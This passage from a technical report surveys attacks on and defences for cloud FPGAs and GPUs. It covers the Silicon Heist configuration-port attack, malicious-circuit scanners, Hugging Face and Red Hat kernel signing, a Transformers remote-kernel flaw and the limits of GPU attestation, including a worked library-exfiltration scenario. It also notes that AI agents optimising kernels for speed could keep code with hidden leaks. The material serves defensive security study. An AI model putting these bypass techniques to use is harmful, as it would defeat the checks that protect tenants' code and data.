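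In *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs*, Etim, Erol and Szefer (2026) used similar sensors to reconstruct, in full size and colour, the input images of an image-recognition circuit on a PYNQ-Z2 lab board. The victim circuit contained only the first layer of the network, and a machine-learning model filled in some of the colour and detail, so the results are less alarming than they sound. Etim and colleagues confirm that the attack is not yet possible on F1 or F2, because no two tenants share an FPGA.

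Even a tenant who rents the whole chip can leak data to the next tenant, because transistors wear slightly differently depending on the values they have held. *Pentimento* (Drewes, Althoff and Weng, 2023) showed that a later renter can load a delay sensor, measure this wear and recover a previous user's data. It also showed that an attacker can extract details of an encrypted design sold on AWS Marketplace. The attacker has to know the physical layout of the victim's design, but not the secret values in it.

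These cloud experiments used F1, which AWS retired in December 2025. They show that malicious designs have passed a provider's checks, but not that the same designs would pass on F2 today.

### A signed design that rewrote itself

Klix, Hahn and colleagues carried out the first successful attack on F2, described in *Silicon Heist*, and it also worked on F1. They used the internal configuration access port (ICAP), which lets a running design change the chip's circuits. AMD's documentation restricted the port to the fixed part of a design, but neither AMD's tools nor AWS's checks enforced this.

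An F2 FPGA consists of three connected chips, each with its own port. AWS's shell leaves the port on the third chip free. The researchers submitted a harmless-looking design that included this port, and AWS checked it, then built and signed an image. Once the design was running, they sent it new configuration data, which it wrote to the third chip through the port. This let them run a ring oscillator, a circuit AWS would have refused to build, without changing the signed image.

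They then used the port to reach the chip's internal debugging interface, which AWS explicitly blocks, and read the FPGA's serial number and security settings. An attacker could also have permanently written their own encryption keys to the third chip, locked AWS out of it and demanded a ransom. The team tested this step only on local hardware, but AWS confirmed that it foresaw no obstacle in the cloud. The attack could not change the shell, which is on the other two chips.

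Klix and colleagues told AWS and AMD about the problem in April 2025. AWS banned the port from customer designs. AMD warned other cloud customers and published an advisory listing 19 affected devices. Klix and colleagues add that a vendor of circuit components could hide the port in a component that other companies build into their designs.

### Scanning for malicious circuits

FPGADefender, an open-source scanner that La and colleagues extended, works like antivirus software for circuits. It reconstructs the circuit from a bitstream, or reads the design checkpoint directly, and searches for known dangerous structures. These include loops through latches and adders, wires that drive unusually many components, and forbidden ports. Each detector returns a score, and the provider decides which scores justify rejecting a design. After 30 hours, an early version had not finished scanning a design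 that filled an F1 chip. La and colleagues' version took 90 seconds, while AWS may need hours to build an image.

Scanners of this kind miss attacks that look like ordinary circuits. *DoS-FPGA* (Nassar, Machauer and colleagues, 2024) cites an attack that uses unusual memory accesses and would escape a scanner built to find oscillators. Another slightly modifies ordinary AES encryption circuits, which a provider could hardly ban, and feeds them inputs that make their power use swing sharply.

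Nassar and colleagues also split an attack among several tenants on one FPGA, each using at most 15% of the chip. The tenants synchronised by sending each other tiny voltage pulses. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time, compared with 30% without coordination. Commercial clouds mostly do not let tenants share an FPGA in this way, partly because of such risks.

Other researchers train machine-learning models to recognise malicious bitstreams. *Security of FPGA as a Service for Reconfigurable Systems* describes a neural network that detected 97.08% of malicious bitstreams and wrongly flagged 4.29% of benign ones. That false-alarm rate would be a problem for a large provider. If 100 of every 100,000 submitted designs were malicious, the network would catch about 97 of them and also flag almost 4,300 harmless designs.

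*MaliGNNoma* (2024) argues that cloud providers should scan the circuit description that customers submit, not the finished bitstream, because providers already check designs at that stage. Bitstream scanners are more useful to someone who receives a bitstream without its design files. *Hardware-Accelerated Line-Rate Bitstream Screening for Secure FPGA Reconfiguration* (2026) reports preliminary results in which moving part of a bitstream scan into hardware cut the delay from seconds to milliseconds.

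Neither kind of scanner would have found the oscillator that Klix and colleagues created, because it did not exist when AWS checked the design. A scanner could have stopped the attack only by rejecting the configuration port. FPGADefender can block chosen components, but someone first has to know that a component is dangerous and add it to the list.

### Why GPU clouds do not work this way

A GPU provider could in principle require source code or PTX, compile every kernel itself and sign the results. This has not become normal practice, and the likely reasons are inferred from how GPUs and FPGAs are used.

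A provider would gain less from compiling customers' GPU kernels than from building their FPGA designs. The main reason to build FPGA designs centrally is to stop customers from wiring the chip into a ring oscillator or a short circuit, which a GPU kernel cannot do. Compiling a kernel also would not show whether it is harmless, and the provider could analyse the code without taking over compilation.

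The provider would also have far more code to process for GPUs. An FPGA tenant can use one image on many machines, so a wait of an hour or more may be acceptable. A small Azure design takes half an hour to process. If PyTorch's compiler had to wait that long for each of five candidate kernels, a single matrix multiplication would need two and a half hours of processing. GPU code compiles much faster, so volume alone probably does not rule out having the provider build and sign it.

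JIT compilation is a bigger obstacle. Every running job would have to rely on the provider's compiler and signing service, so any delay or outage there would hold up the tenant's work. Providers that control the driver already do some of this compilation, since the driver compiles PTX. Tenants who install the driver in their own virtual machines would have to give up control of it.

Finally, the provider would see the tenant's code. FPGA customers already accept this. They can encrypt a checkpoint before uploading it, but La and colleagues point out that AWS could break the encryption, so customers have to trust AWS with their designs. An AI company that rents GPUs may regard its kernels as trade secrets, especially if the provider also develops AI models. Handing over the source would also defeat much of the purpose of using a TEE.

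## Signatures on GPU kernels, libraries and models

An image policy checks the files that exist when a job starts. Many AI programs later download or compile GPU kernels and load them into the same process, so a job can pass the policy and still run kernels that nobody has checked. In 2026, Hugging Face and Red Hat each described a way to sign kernels directly. Both systems worked for kernels compiled in advance, but neither covered everything a typical AI job executes.

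### Kernels that arrive after the container starts

Hugging Face runs the Hub, a website where developers share AI models and, more recently, GPU kernels. Its Python package, `kernels`, lets a program load these kernels. Suppose a tenant's signed image contains PyTorch, this package and a script that loads version 1 of `kernels-community/activation`. The package downloads the kernel while the script is running, so the image's digest covers the script but not the kernel's code.

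"Version 1" can also mean different code at different times. According to Hugging Face's *Kernel requirements*, each major version is a branch of the kernel's repository, and a branch can hold successive revisions. Two jobs started a week apart from the same signed image could therefore run different machine code. A tenant can prevent this by requesting an exact commit, a fixed state of the repository. Alternatively, the tenant can record the kernel in a lock file and download it while building the image, so that the image's digest covers the kernel too.

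The package can list every kernel loaded in a running process, which is useful for an audit. However, according to Hugging Face's *Kernels API Reference*, the list gives the source repository only for kernels loaded with the ordinary download command. The field is blank for kernels loaded from a lock file or a local folder, so tenants who use these safer methods have a less complete record.

The `LOCAL_KERNELS` environment variable, which Hugging Face's *Releases* describes as a testing aid, replaces a Hub kernel with one from a local folder without any change to the script. Anyone who can edit a job's environment variables could use it to substitute other code, including code from an unsigned mounted folder like the one that passed the image check in NVIDIA's tests.

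JIT-compiled kernels are harder to control because, even if a tenant fixes the source and compiler versions, there is no machine code to check until the job is running.

### Hugging Face's approved publishers

A kernel from the Hugging Face Hub runs with all the rights of the Python process that loads it. Hugging Face's *🤗 Kernels* (July 6, 2026) describes two restrictions on who can supply these kernels.

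The first applies to uploads. Ordinary Hub users must request permission to publish kernels, and Hugging Face decides each case individually. Kernels used to share a repository type with models, but Hugging Face's *Migrating from older versions* explains that the package now loads only from a dedicated kernel type, which requires this permission. Hugging Face's *Migrate from older versions* announced that the company would start removing the old repositories on September 13, 2026.

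The second restriction is that, by default, the package loads kernels only from "trusted publishers", organisations that Hugging Face says the community trusts to act in good faith. Loading any other kernel causes an error unless the developer adds `trust_remote_code=True` to the request. An organisation can have permission to upload kernels without being a trusted publisher. `Atlas-Inference/gdn`, Hugging Face's example of a kernel that needs this setting, is already on the Hub.

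The opt-out is crude because it accepts anything in the chosen repository. A developer might prefer to accept only kernels signed by particular people or build systems. The package lets developers list these identities, but as of June 2026 it ignored the list, printed a warning and applied the default publisher check.

This amounts to an allow-list of organisations, which is only as secure as their Hub accounts. If someone steals a trusted publisher's password or access token, they can upload a malicious kernel that passes both restrictions. Hugging Face added signatures to deal with this case.

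### How Hugging Face builds and signs a kernel

The signing process separates the right to upload a kernel from the ability to sign it:

1. The company's build tool, `kernel-builder`, compiles the source using Nix, a system that isolates the build from other software on the machine. It also embeds an identifier of the source commit in the kernel.
2. The tool writes a metadata file, which contains a digest of the kernel's other files.
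3. An automated GitHub workflow signs the metadata with a short-lived Sigstore key.
4. To check the kernel, a user runs `kernels verify-signature`. According to Hugging Face's *kernels verify-signature*, the command checks that the signer is on an approved list, that the metadata matches the signature and that the other files match the digest.

The approved signer is a particular GitHub workflow in a particular repository. An attacker with a stolen Hub password can upload a file but cannot make that workflow sign it.

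Hugging Face also wants its kernel builds to be reproducible, but its *Security* describes full reproducibility as "a goal we are working toward". Until then, a mismatch between a rebuilt kernel and the published one could come from either tampering or a harmless difference between builds. The embedded commit identifier is much weaker evidence, because someone who alters the code during the build can still embed the identifier of a clean commit.

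The same guidance tells maintainers never to accept a contribution that includes compiled files, because those files may be malicious even if the source looks fine. Maintainers should review the source, merge it and compile it on their own machines.

The protections overlap only partly. This table assumes that the user runs the signature check and that the build is fully reproducible:

| What the attacker does | Publisher check | Signature check | Rebuilding from source |
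|---|---|---|---|
| Uploads a kernel from an unapproved account | Refuses it | Refuses it | Depends on the kernel |
| Steals a trusted publisher's Hub password | Accepts it | Refuses it | Exposes code missing from the source |
| Makes the approved workflow insert code during the build | Accepts it | Accepts it | Exposes the added code |
| Gets malicious code into the published source | Accepts it | Accepts it | Finds a match |

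As of July 2026, the package did not check signatures when loading a kernel, because Hugging Face wanted to test the feature further. Someone with only a stolen Hub password could therefore still have attacked anyone who used the default settings.

Users could run the check by hand, but not every kernel had a signature. In Hugging Face's sample output, a simple kernel called `relu` passes and `flash-attn2` fails because it has no signature. `flash-attn2` speeds up attention, the step in which a language model relates the words of a text to one another. It comes from the organisation `kernels-community`, whose attention kernels load without any opt-out, according to Hugging Face's *Loading kernels*.

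A manual check also covers only the files available at that moment. If a maintainer or an intruder later adds a revision to the version 1 branch, a new machine could download code the user never checked. Requesting an exact commit avoids this.

Hugging Face has released newer versions since July, including 0.18.3 in November, but it is unclear whether any of them verifies signatures at load time.

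Linux can check the signature on a driver module as it loads the module. Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel module signing facility* notes that this avoids having to trust ordinary user programs. A check inside the `kernels` package, by contrast, would run in the same process as the GPU kernels it loads, so a malicious kernel that was already loaded could probably disable the check for the next one.

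### Ways past the consent check

A default refusal works only if no route to the loader bypasses it. Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used library for running AI models, had a route that bypassed it. Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* describes how a model's configuration file could name an outside kernel repository, whose code Transformers would download and run. Loading the model normally was enough to trigger this, even with `trust_remote_code` set to false.

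Pluto found that the flaw affected Transformers from version 4.56.0, released in August 2025, until version 5.3.0 in March 2026, on installations that also had the `kernels` package. *CVE-2026-4372*, an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists all versions before 5.3.0 as affected. SecurityBrief US reported that the fix stops the configuration file from choosing the kernel in this way and requires explicit consent before untrusted kernels load.

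Signing the model would not have prevented this attack, because the attacker could have published and signed the model. The configuration file counts as data, so a user might reasonably assume it can't introduce new machine code.

CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (September 2026) reported a milder flaw in Transformers versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1. The library saved a Python file from a model's repository to the user's disk before asking for consent to run remote code, but executed the file only after the user consented.

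### A signed cache for Triton

Triton compiles a kernel from Python-like source while the program runs, then caches the result so later runs can skip compilation. According to Red Hat's *Protecting Triton kernel deployments with cryptographic signatures* (2026), Triton loads a cached kernel if its "signature" and arguments match the request. Here "signature" means the function's name and inputs, not a cryptographic signature. Triton makes no further checks, so it may load a file that someone has replaced or a disk error has damaged. Red Hat is unsure whether an attacker could fully exploit this but expects it could at least cause crashes and corrupted data.

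Red Hat's solution, published in February 2026, is a second cache of signed kernels. A company runs its program at small scale so that Triton compiles the kernels it needs. The company then tests the kernels, copies the approved ones to a new location and signs them with its private key. The production machines need only the public key to verify the signatures.

Triton lets users replace its cache manager, the component that finds cached files. Red Hat's version can search several caches in order. When it finds a kernel in a signed cache, it verifies the files before giving their locations to Triton's loader. If a signature is wrong, it raises an error, which usually stops the program.

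The cache manager only finds the files and does not load them, so an attacker with write access might be able to swap a file between the check and the load. Red Hat suggests using signatures alongside read-only container images, which would make such a swap much harder.

Red Hat's tool cannot sign a kernel during JIT compilation. When Triton compiles a kernel, it records the locations of the resulting files in an index. Moving the files to the signed cache requires editing the index, which would invalidate any existing signature on the index.

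Triton's developers could perhaps change how the index works, but to sign new kernels automatically, each production machine would still need access to a signing key. An attacker who took over the machine could use that key to sign anything, so the signature would show only that this machine had produced the kernel. Red Hat's approach of compiling, testing and signing in advance lets a person or a test suite reject a kernel before it is signed.

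### Red Hat's corrupted-kernel test

Red Hat demonstrated the system on an AMD machine with a Triton example program that adds two lists of numbers. Starting from an empty cache, the program created three directories. The team copied the directory containing the addition kernel's seven files to a new folder and signed the files. It then turned on the new cache manager, deleted the original kernel and ran the program again. No new copy appeared in the ordinary cache, so Triton had used the signed kernel without recompiling it.

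The team then overwrote one of the signed files with 4,096 random bytes. On the next run, the program stopped with the error "Invalid signature".

The damaged file, `add_kernel.amdgcn`, normally contains human-readable assembly code, while the machine code for the GPU is in `add_kernel.hsaco`. The test therefore shows that the signature check covers more than the code the GPU executes. Red Hat did not report a run with the damaged file and no signature check, so it is unclear what harm the damage would have caused.

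Random damage is also easier to handle than a deliberate attack. The test setup kept the public key and the configuration in the user's home directory and turned the check on with an environment variable. An intruder who could change those files or that variable could probably substitute another key or turn the check off.

The team also didn't sign the small compiled programs in Triton's cache that connect Triton to the driver. Triton doesn't load these programs through the normal kernel mechanism. If an attacker can alter them, signing the addition kernel may not help much.

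### Fallback and separate caches

In Red Hat's test configuration, a damaged kernel stops the job, but if a kernel is missing from the signed cache, Triton falls back to JIT compilation and saves the result in the ordinary, unsigned cache. An attacker who could delete the signed kernel and write to the ordinary cache might therefore get Triton to load an unsigned kernel.

Turning fallback off should close this gap, but the job would then presumably fail whenever it needed a kernel that nobody had compiled during testing. This could happen, for example, if a customer sent a prompt longer than any in the test suite.

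PyTorch and vLLM are a bigger limitation because many tenants use Triton only through them. Both take compiled kernels from Triton and then manage them with their own loaders and caches. Red Hat says its check can run only once, when PyTorch or vLLM first calls Triton. Later loads come from the calling program's cache and bypass the check. Checking those loads would require similar changes to PyTorch and vLLM.

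Red Hat presented the signed cache as work in development, not as a supported product. For now, it is probably most useful to a company that runs Triton directly, uses a predictable set of kernels and wants to keep them unchanged across many machines.

### Libraries from package registries

Tenants download many of their libraries from package registries, such as PyPI for Python. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) explains why a registry's signature can mean very different things.

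The Linux distributions Debian and Fedora compile packages on their own machines from source that approved packagers upload, so their signatures show that the distribution built the package. Programming language registries accept finished files from anyone with an account. If such a registry signs a file, the signature shows only that the download matches the upload, and someone who uploads a file with a stolen access token gets the same signature as the real author.

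Several registries now offer "trusted publishing", in which an automated build job proves its identity to the registry and receives a short-lived credential. A build job allowed to upload a particular package is called a "trusted publisher". The Hugging Face Hub uses the same term for an organisation whose kernels load by default.

Hugging Face uses trusted publishing for the `kernels` package. PyPI's *kernels* page shows that PyPI verified on November 12, 2026 that version 0.18.3 came from the registered publisher. Users can therefore check the package's origin, even if they have no such evidence for the kernels it loads.

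PyPI's record identifies who uploaded the package but does not provide full build provenance. Neither the record nor full build provenance protects users if an attacker takes over the workflow, because, as Nesbitt points out, the workflow's identity is now the credential for publishing.

### Signed models

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a specification for signing AI models with a manifest of file hashes. The signature covers the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which converts text into numbers.

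NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. One of its examples is a 131 GB version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature identifies NVIDIA as the publisher of this version, not Meta, which trained the original model.

A publisher can also sign a model with a temporary Sigstore key and record the signature in a transparency log. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* argues that this guards against a rogue employee who releases a model in the company's name, though only if the company monitors the log. Sigstore described provenance for the training process as a future step.

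Model signatures also leave out most of the code that runs the model. If the model's folder includes a Python script, the manifest can cover it, but PyTorch, cuBLAS, the GPU kernels and the driver come from elsewhere. If a signed configuration file names a kernel on the Hub, the signature protects the kernel's name but not its contents. A tenant could therefore verify the model's signature and still run the model with a malicious kernel.

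### How common signatures are

Registries and publishers have announced many signing tools, but these announcements give little indication of how many files carry valid signatures. NVIDIA's claim of complete coverage applies only to the models it publishes itself. IBM's *Signature verification* describes the company's signing of its own models as experimental. Hugging Face's announcement does not give the number of signed kernels, and there seems to be no published figure for GPU kernels in general.

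Counting files that have a signature attached would overstate the protection. A better survey would take a dated sample from each registry and check whether each signature is valid and comes from the signer users should expect. It would also weight kernels and models by downloads, since one unsigned attention kernel may run on far more machines than hundreds of rarely used signed ones. The survey would still not show how many users check the signatures.

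Automatic signing could quickly increase the share of signed models. OpenSSF describes a prototype with Kaggle, a site that hosts AI models, in which the site signs each model during upload with the uploader's account identity, so authors do not have to change how they work. But an attacker who takes over an author's account would probably get a valid signature too, and this risk could remain even if nearly every model on the site were signed.

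### Kernels written by AI agents

Hugging Face has designed its tools partly for AI agents that write GPU kernels. An agent can create a project, compile a kernel, measure its speed on several kinds of accelerator and use the results to improve it. Hugging Face also supplies "skills", files that help coding assistants such as Claude and Codex with this work. In July 2026, the company said this way of developing kernels was still at an early stage.

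If an agent writes a kernel and an approved workflow compiles and signs it, the signature identifies the workflow and the repository, just as it would for a kernel written by a person. Hugging Face's description of the metadata lists the kernel's name, version, licence and source repository, but no field for an author or for the AI model that wrote the code.

Several parties could claim authorship of an AI-generated kernel. A developer requested it, an AI company trained the model that generated it, and someone else may have written the skill file that shaped the result. A tenant would probably find it more useful to know who reviewed the kernel and who will fix it if something goes wrong. The organisation that signs the kernel can take on that responsibility, but the signature alone does not show that anyone there read the code.

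Reproducible builds link the published kernel only to the agent's source. An outsider usually can't regenerate that source by rerunning the agent, because a language model can produce different code from the same instructions. A record of the prompt, model version and skill files would help an investigator, but it could not replace a review of the source.

Thorough code review may also be harder to sustain. Hugging Face tells maintainers to read every changed line, even in contributions from people they trust, but an agent can produce many versions of a kernel in the time a person takes to read one. The agent chooses between versions using measurements that favour speed, so it could keep a fast kernel that has a hidden leak.

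Agents also have to run their kernels to measure them, so the test machine executes code that nobody has signed or reviewed, with all the permissions of the test process. If that process can reach signing credentials or the approved build workflow, a bad kernel could compromise the signing system before anyone decides whether to publish the kernel. Developers can reduce this risk by testing on isolated machines and letting only a separate workflow sign the final version.

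An agent could also write a kernel during a tenant's job to suit data that has just arrived, so neither the source nor the machine code would exist when the job started. The tenant could approve the agent, its instructions and the compiler in advance, but nobody could review the kernel without pausing the job.

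## What attestation of a rented GPU covers

Attestation lets a tenant request evidence of what is running on a machine it does not control, whereas signatures and allow-lists mostly apply to files before they run. NVIDIA has offered attestation on its data-centre GPUs since the Hopper generation, as part of its confidential computing feature. A valid GPU report shows that the chip is a genuine NVIDIA product running firmware that NVIDIA approved. It does not identify the GPU kernels that the chip executes. The tenant has to look for that information on the CPU side, where an ordinary report covers only the software that started the virtual machine.

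### From power-on to a verified report

NVIDIA has published an outline of the process but keeps most of the firmware closed. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed many of the details for the H100, a Hopper GPU, from open-source driver code, patents and intercepted messages. The process runs roughly as follows:

1. When the GPU powers on, boot code inside its security processor checks the signature on that processor's firmware. Some boards have an extra security chip that checks it as well.
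2. The driver, which runs inside the tenant's confidential VM, sends over the firmware for the GPU System Processor. The security processor verifies NVIDIA's signature on the first part of this firmware, which then verifies the rest.
3. The driver and the GPU agree on a shared secret and derive 44 keys from it to protect the traffic between them.
4. The GPU blocks the host from its protected memory and from most of its control registers.
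5. A verifier sends the GPU a random number and asks for a report. The GPU includes the number in the report, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
6. The verifier checks the GPU's certificates, the report's signature and the measurements. If everything matches, the tenant can switch the GPU to its "ready" state.

The signature depends on a secret key that NVIDIA burns into fuses in each GPU during manufacturing. The GPU combines this key with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, which it uses to sign the reports. Five certificates link this signing key to NVIDIA. The GPU supplies one for the signing key and one for the device, and the driver supplies those for the factory's signing authority, the GPU model and NVIDIA's root authority. A tampered driver could supply a false root certificate, so the verifier uses its own copy. It also checks with an NVIDIA service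 whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.

The report contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component or setting. To interpret them, the verifier reads the driver and firmware versions from the report and downloads two files of reference values that NVIDIA publishes and signs. One is for the driver and the other for the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the GPU board. The records have only generic numbered names, so an outsider can't easily tell which component each hash belongs to.

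NVIDIA makes the chip, signs the firmware and supplies the reference values that attestation checks against. CENSUS's *Challenging the boundaries of CC*, an evaluation of confidential GPUs in the cloud, found that the basic attestation steps worked as expected. It criticised the concentration of trust in vendors and the use of firmware that outsiders cannot verify.

### What the GPU measures

NVIDIA lists six kinds of item that a verifier checks against the reference files:

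- the fixed hardware configuration
- the firmware, including the VBIOS
- the state of the hardware during start-up
- the GPU's state and configuration while it runs
- driver microcode, which the driver loads onto processors inside the GPU
- signed proprietary data

The list does not include the tenant's GPU kernels, PyTorch, cuBLAS or the model. The fourth item does not cover kernels because NVIDIA generates the reference values when it builds a driver or a VBIOS, and NVIDIA cannot have a reference value for a kernel that a tenant compiles later.

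Gu and colleagues classify kernel code, like the model's weights, as data the driver must encrypt on its way to the GPU. Encryption keeps the host from reading or changing a kernel in transit, but the tenant cannot use it to determine who wrote the kernel or which version arrived.

The word "driver" in a GPU report is easy to misread. In the NVIDIA forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer describes loading a modified driver module and finding that verification still passed. According to the reply, the GPU measures the firmware that the driver loads onto it, but NVIDIA's attestation does not directly check the driver module in the host CPU's memory.

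Intel (2026) publishes a sample result for a machine with Blackwell GPUs. For each GPU, it gives the driver and VBIOS versions, the results of the certificate checks, and whether secure boot is on and debugging is off. No field identifies a container, a process or a GPU kernel.

### Why the CPU needs its own report

Intel warns that a GPU on its own is not a complete trusted execution environment (TEE). The application and the driver run on the CPU. The application handles the model's weights and the customers' data unencrypted, and the driver negotiates the keys that protect them in transit to the GPU. Someone who could alter either program could copy the data before the GPU's protection applied.

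With NVIDIA's GPUs, software on the CPU encrypts the data for the GPU, so both the CPU and the GPU need a trusted execution environment (TEE). Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes an alternative that needs only one TEE, on the accelerator, because the CPU forwards encrypted data that only the accelerator can decrypt.

Intel's attestation service can check the CPU's report, send the GPU's report to NVIDIA and return one signed result for up to eight GPUs. If NVIDIA's service is down, the tenant gets no result. A local verifier reduces this dependence but still needs NVIDIA's reference values and revocation data.

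The CPU's report has a gap of its own. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, explain how AMD's processors measure a confidential VM. While the VM is being assembled, a security processor adds its memory one page at a time and updates a running hash:

`new hash = SHA-384(old hash, hash of page contents, address, page type, permissions)`

Changing one byte of a fully measured page, or loading the same pages in a different order, changes the final value. In a typical VM, this value covers the virtual firmware, the Linux kernel, its command line, a small initial file system and the starting state of the CPU. It does not cover file systems the VM mounts later, code it downloads or anything that changes while it runs.

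A tenant can use dm-verity, a Linux feature, to extend the coverage to a disk. The tenant puts a single hash that represents the whole disk into the measured boot files, and Linux then checks each block against that hash when reading the disk. This can protect the driver module, PyTorch and the tenant's script if they are on the disk when the tenant computes the hash.

### A malicious library that passes both checks

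Suppose a company serves its private language model from a rented H100 in a confidential VM. The VM's disk, protected by dm-verity, contains PyTorch and a script.

1. At 9:00, the VM starts. AMD's security processor computes the launch hash.
2. At 9:05, the company checks the CPU and GPU reports. Both are valid, so it sends the key that decrypts the model's weights.
3. At 9:10, the script downloads a faster matrix multiplication library from an outside vendor. An attacker has compromised the vendor's build system, and the library copies the weights to a server on the internet.
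4. At 9:15, the company requests two new reports with a new random number. Both are valid again.

The CPU's launch hash has not changed because AMD's processor finished computing it at 9:00. The GPU's records still match NVIDIA's reference values because the library did not change the firmware. Requesting reports every minute would not have exposed the library, since loading it changes no field in either report.

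The encryption did not protect the weights either, because the library ran in the same process as the model.

If the company had included the library in its disk image, the launch hash would have covered it indirectly, and the company could have noticed if someone swapped in a different version. But if the company had already approved the compromised version, both reports would have been valid from the start.

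### Testing the connection between the CPU and the H100

Gu and colleagues, of IBM Research and Ohio State University, also tested whether a hostile host could read or alter the traffic between a confidential VM and its GPU. The VM and GPU cannot directly read each other's protected memory, so they exchange data through ordinary shared memory, which the host can also read. Anything sensitive there must be encrypted, signed or both.

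The team used a server with AMD processors and eight H100s, and assigned one GPU to a confidential VM. They added logging to NVIDIA's open-source drivers and replaced OpenSSL, the encryption library that CUDA uses, with a version that recorded each call. They then inspected the shared memory from the host.

They also read every register address that the GPU exposes to the host, about 4.2 million. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the addresses returned a non-zero value, compared with 0.02% (1,042 addresses) with it on. Public documentation doesn't cover what most of these registers do, so the team asked NVIDIA why they need to stay accessible.

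The team identified six paths between the VM and the GPU:

| Path | Purpose | What the host could see or change |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU System Processor | Managing the GPU | The contents were encrypted, but the queue's headers were readable. Changing them might repeat, reorder or skip commands. |
| Driver memory transfers | Moving the driver's data | The contents were encrypted, but 4,096-byte transfers took noticeably longer than small ones, which could reveal their size. |
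| Memory faults | Reporting invalid memory accesses | The contents were encrypted, but the host could see when a new fault arrived. The team rated this a low risk. |
| Unified memory | Managing memory shared by the CPU and GPU | Some queue positions and completion signals in the set-up channel were unprotected. Signatures should still stop forged commands. |
| Memory scrubbing | Erasing freed GPU memory | The commands were signed but readable, and the host could alter the signal that erasing had finished. |
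| CUDA | Moving kernels, weights and user data, and launching kernels | Unknown, because the software is closed. |

The command queue was easier to find than it should have been, because the table that lists its memory addresses begins with the table's own address. An attacker can check the start of each 4,096-byte page until one contains its own address, then follow the table's other entries to the queue.

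These leaks reveal more about activity than about content. Gu and colleagues do not report recovering a model's weights or making the GPU run a forged command. They recommend encrypting the headers as well as the commands, and making the timing of memory transfers less informative.

The CUDA path matters most for provenance, but it is the one the researchers could say least about. They saw CUDA's closed driver library obtain encryption keys but could not follow how it used them to send kernels to the GPU. They call their account of that step "reasoned speculation".

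The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA's product security team, but their paper does not include a reply. An earlier driver version reused a key from elsewhere for memory scrubbing. Newer drivers have two keys dedicated to it, though one was still unused. The paper does not say that NVIDIA made this change in response to the findings.

### What confidential mode costs on Blackwell

NVIDIA left traffic between Hopper GPUs unencrypted for performance reasons, but Blackwell GPUs can encrypt it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measures the performance overhead on a server with eight B200 GPUs and Intel processors. Each workload ran with confidential computing on and off, using the same machine and disks. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which develops a confidential computing platform, so they have an interest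 in reporting a low overhead. They note that NVIDIA has independently reported similar results.

| Workload | Performance cost |
|---|---|
| Serving a model on one GPU, with patched software and full CUDA graphs | Under 1% |
| Serving a 229-billion-parameter model on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| Serving the same model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10% to 13% |
| Serving a model on one GPU with unmodified software, launching each kernel separately | About 35% to 39% |

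The large difference between the first and last rows comes mainly from how the software launches kernels. Each launch took 3.45 microseconds with confidential mode off and 15.7 with it on, because the command crosses an encrypted channel. A CUDA graph avoids most of the added time by recording a sequence of kernels and submitting them together.

Asad and Grunseid demonstrated this with a small program that imitated one step of text generation, which needs about 181 kernel launches. When the program launched each kernel separately, confidential mode increased the time per step from 2,644 to 6,358 microseconds. When it launched them together as a CUDA graph, the time rose only from 2,500 to 2,589 microseconds. Slower launches account for about 2,200 of the 3,700 microseconds added without the graph, so other delays must also contribute.

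Training has more overhead because the GPUs constantly exchange data, which must be encrypted even with a CUDA graph. The benchmark did not measure how long it takes to perform attestation or start a confidential VM, which could matter to tenants who run many short jobs.

Confidential mode also makes it harder to find out which kernels ran. The developer with the A100 used GPU tracing to discover which kernels cuBLAS selected, but a tenant in confidential mode can't do this with NVIDIA's profiler, which turns off its GPU tracing in that mode to keep protected data from leaking.

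In confidential mode, some GPU timers become unreliable and can return negative values, so Asad and Grunseid warn against trusting automatic kernel selection that depends on them. PyTorch's compiler chooses between suppliers' kernels by timing them. If it uses an affected timer, turning on confidential mode could change which supplier's kernel a tenant runs.

### Checking containers that start after boot

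*C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) describes a version of Kubernetes, also developed at Confidential.ai, that extends checks to containers. C8s can run on a cloud provider's managed Kubernetes service without requiring trust in the provider's central controller. The controller can request that any container start, but software inside a confidential VM accepts or rejects the request.

By default, C8s gives a separate confidential VM to each pod, which is Kubernetes' term for a group of containers that run together. The VM downloads its container image after booting, so the launch hash can't include the image. Instead, C8s puts one of three controls into the part of the VM that the hardware measures:

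- **A list of image hashes.** The VM accepts only those images. Each change to the list also changes the launch hash, which is inconvenient for companies that update their software often.
- **The customer's public key.** The VM accepts any image the customer has signed. The launch hash stays the same when the customer signs a new version. This is the default for platforms with many customers.
- **Encrypted images.** A key service releases the decryption key only to a VM with the right measurements. This keeps the image secret but does not by itself prove which image is running.

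With either of the first two controls, a valid launch hash proves which rule the VM started with, and the tenant can work out from that rule which images the VM would accept. If the rule relies on a signing key, the VM could accept any image the customer has ever signed, including an old one with a known flaw.

C8s can also treat a whole machine as one confidential VM. A plugin then compares each image with a signed allow-list before its container starts. In this mode, several pods can share a GPU, but only ordinary Linux isolation separates them, so Asad and colleagues recommend no more than one tenant per machine where security requirements are high. A pod with its own VM needs a whole GPU or a whole hardware partition. CENSUS found that Multi-Instance GPU, NVIDIA's form of partitioning, was unavailable in the confidential configurations it evaluated.

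C8s can withhold a model's decryption key until the VM passes attestation, its image is approved and the key's policy permits that combination. This would have stopped the attack at 9:10 if the malicious library had arrived in an unapproved image. It would probably not have stopped an approved script from downloading the library, because C8s checks images rather than each file that a program loads. But C8s also allows outgoing connections only to verified destinations, which might have kept the library from sending the weights out.

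### Recording each item as it loads

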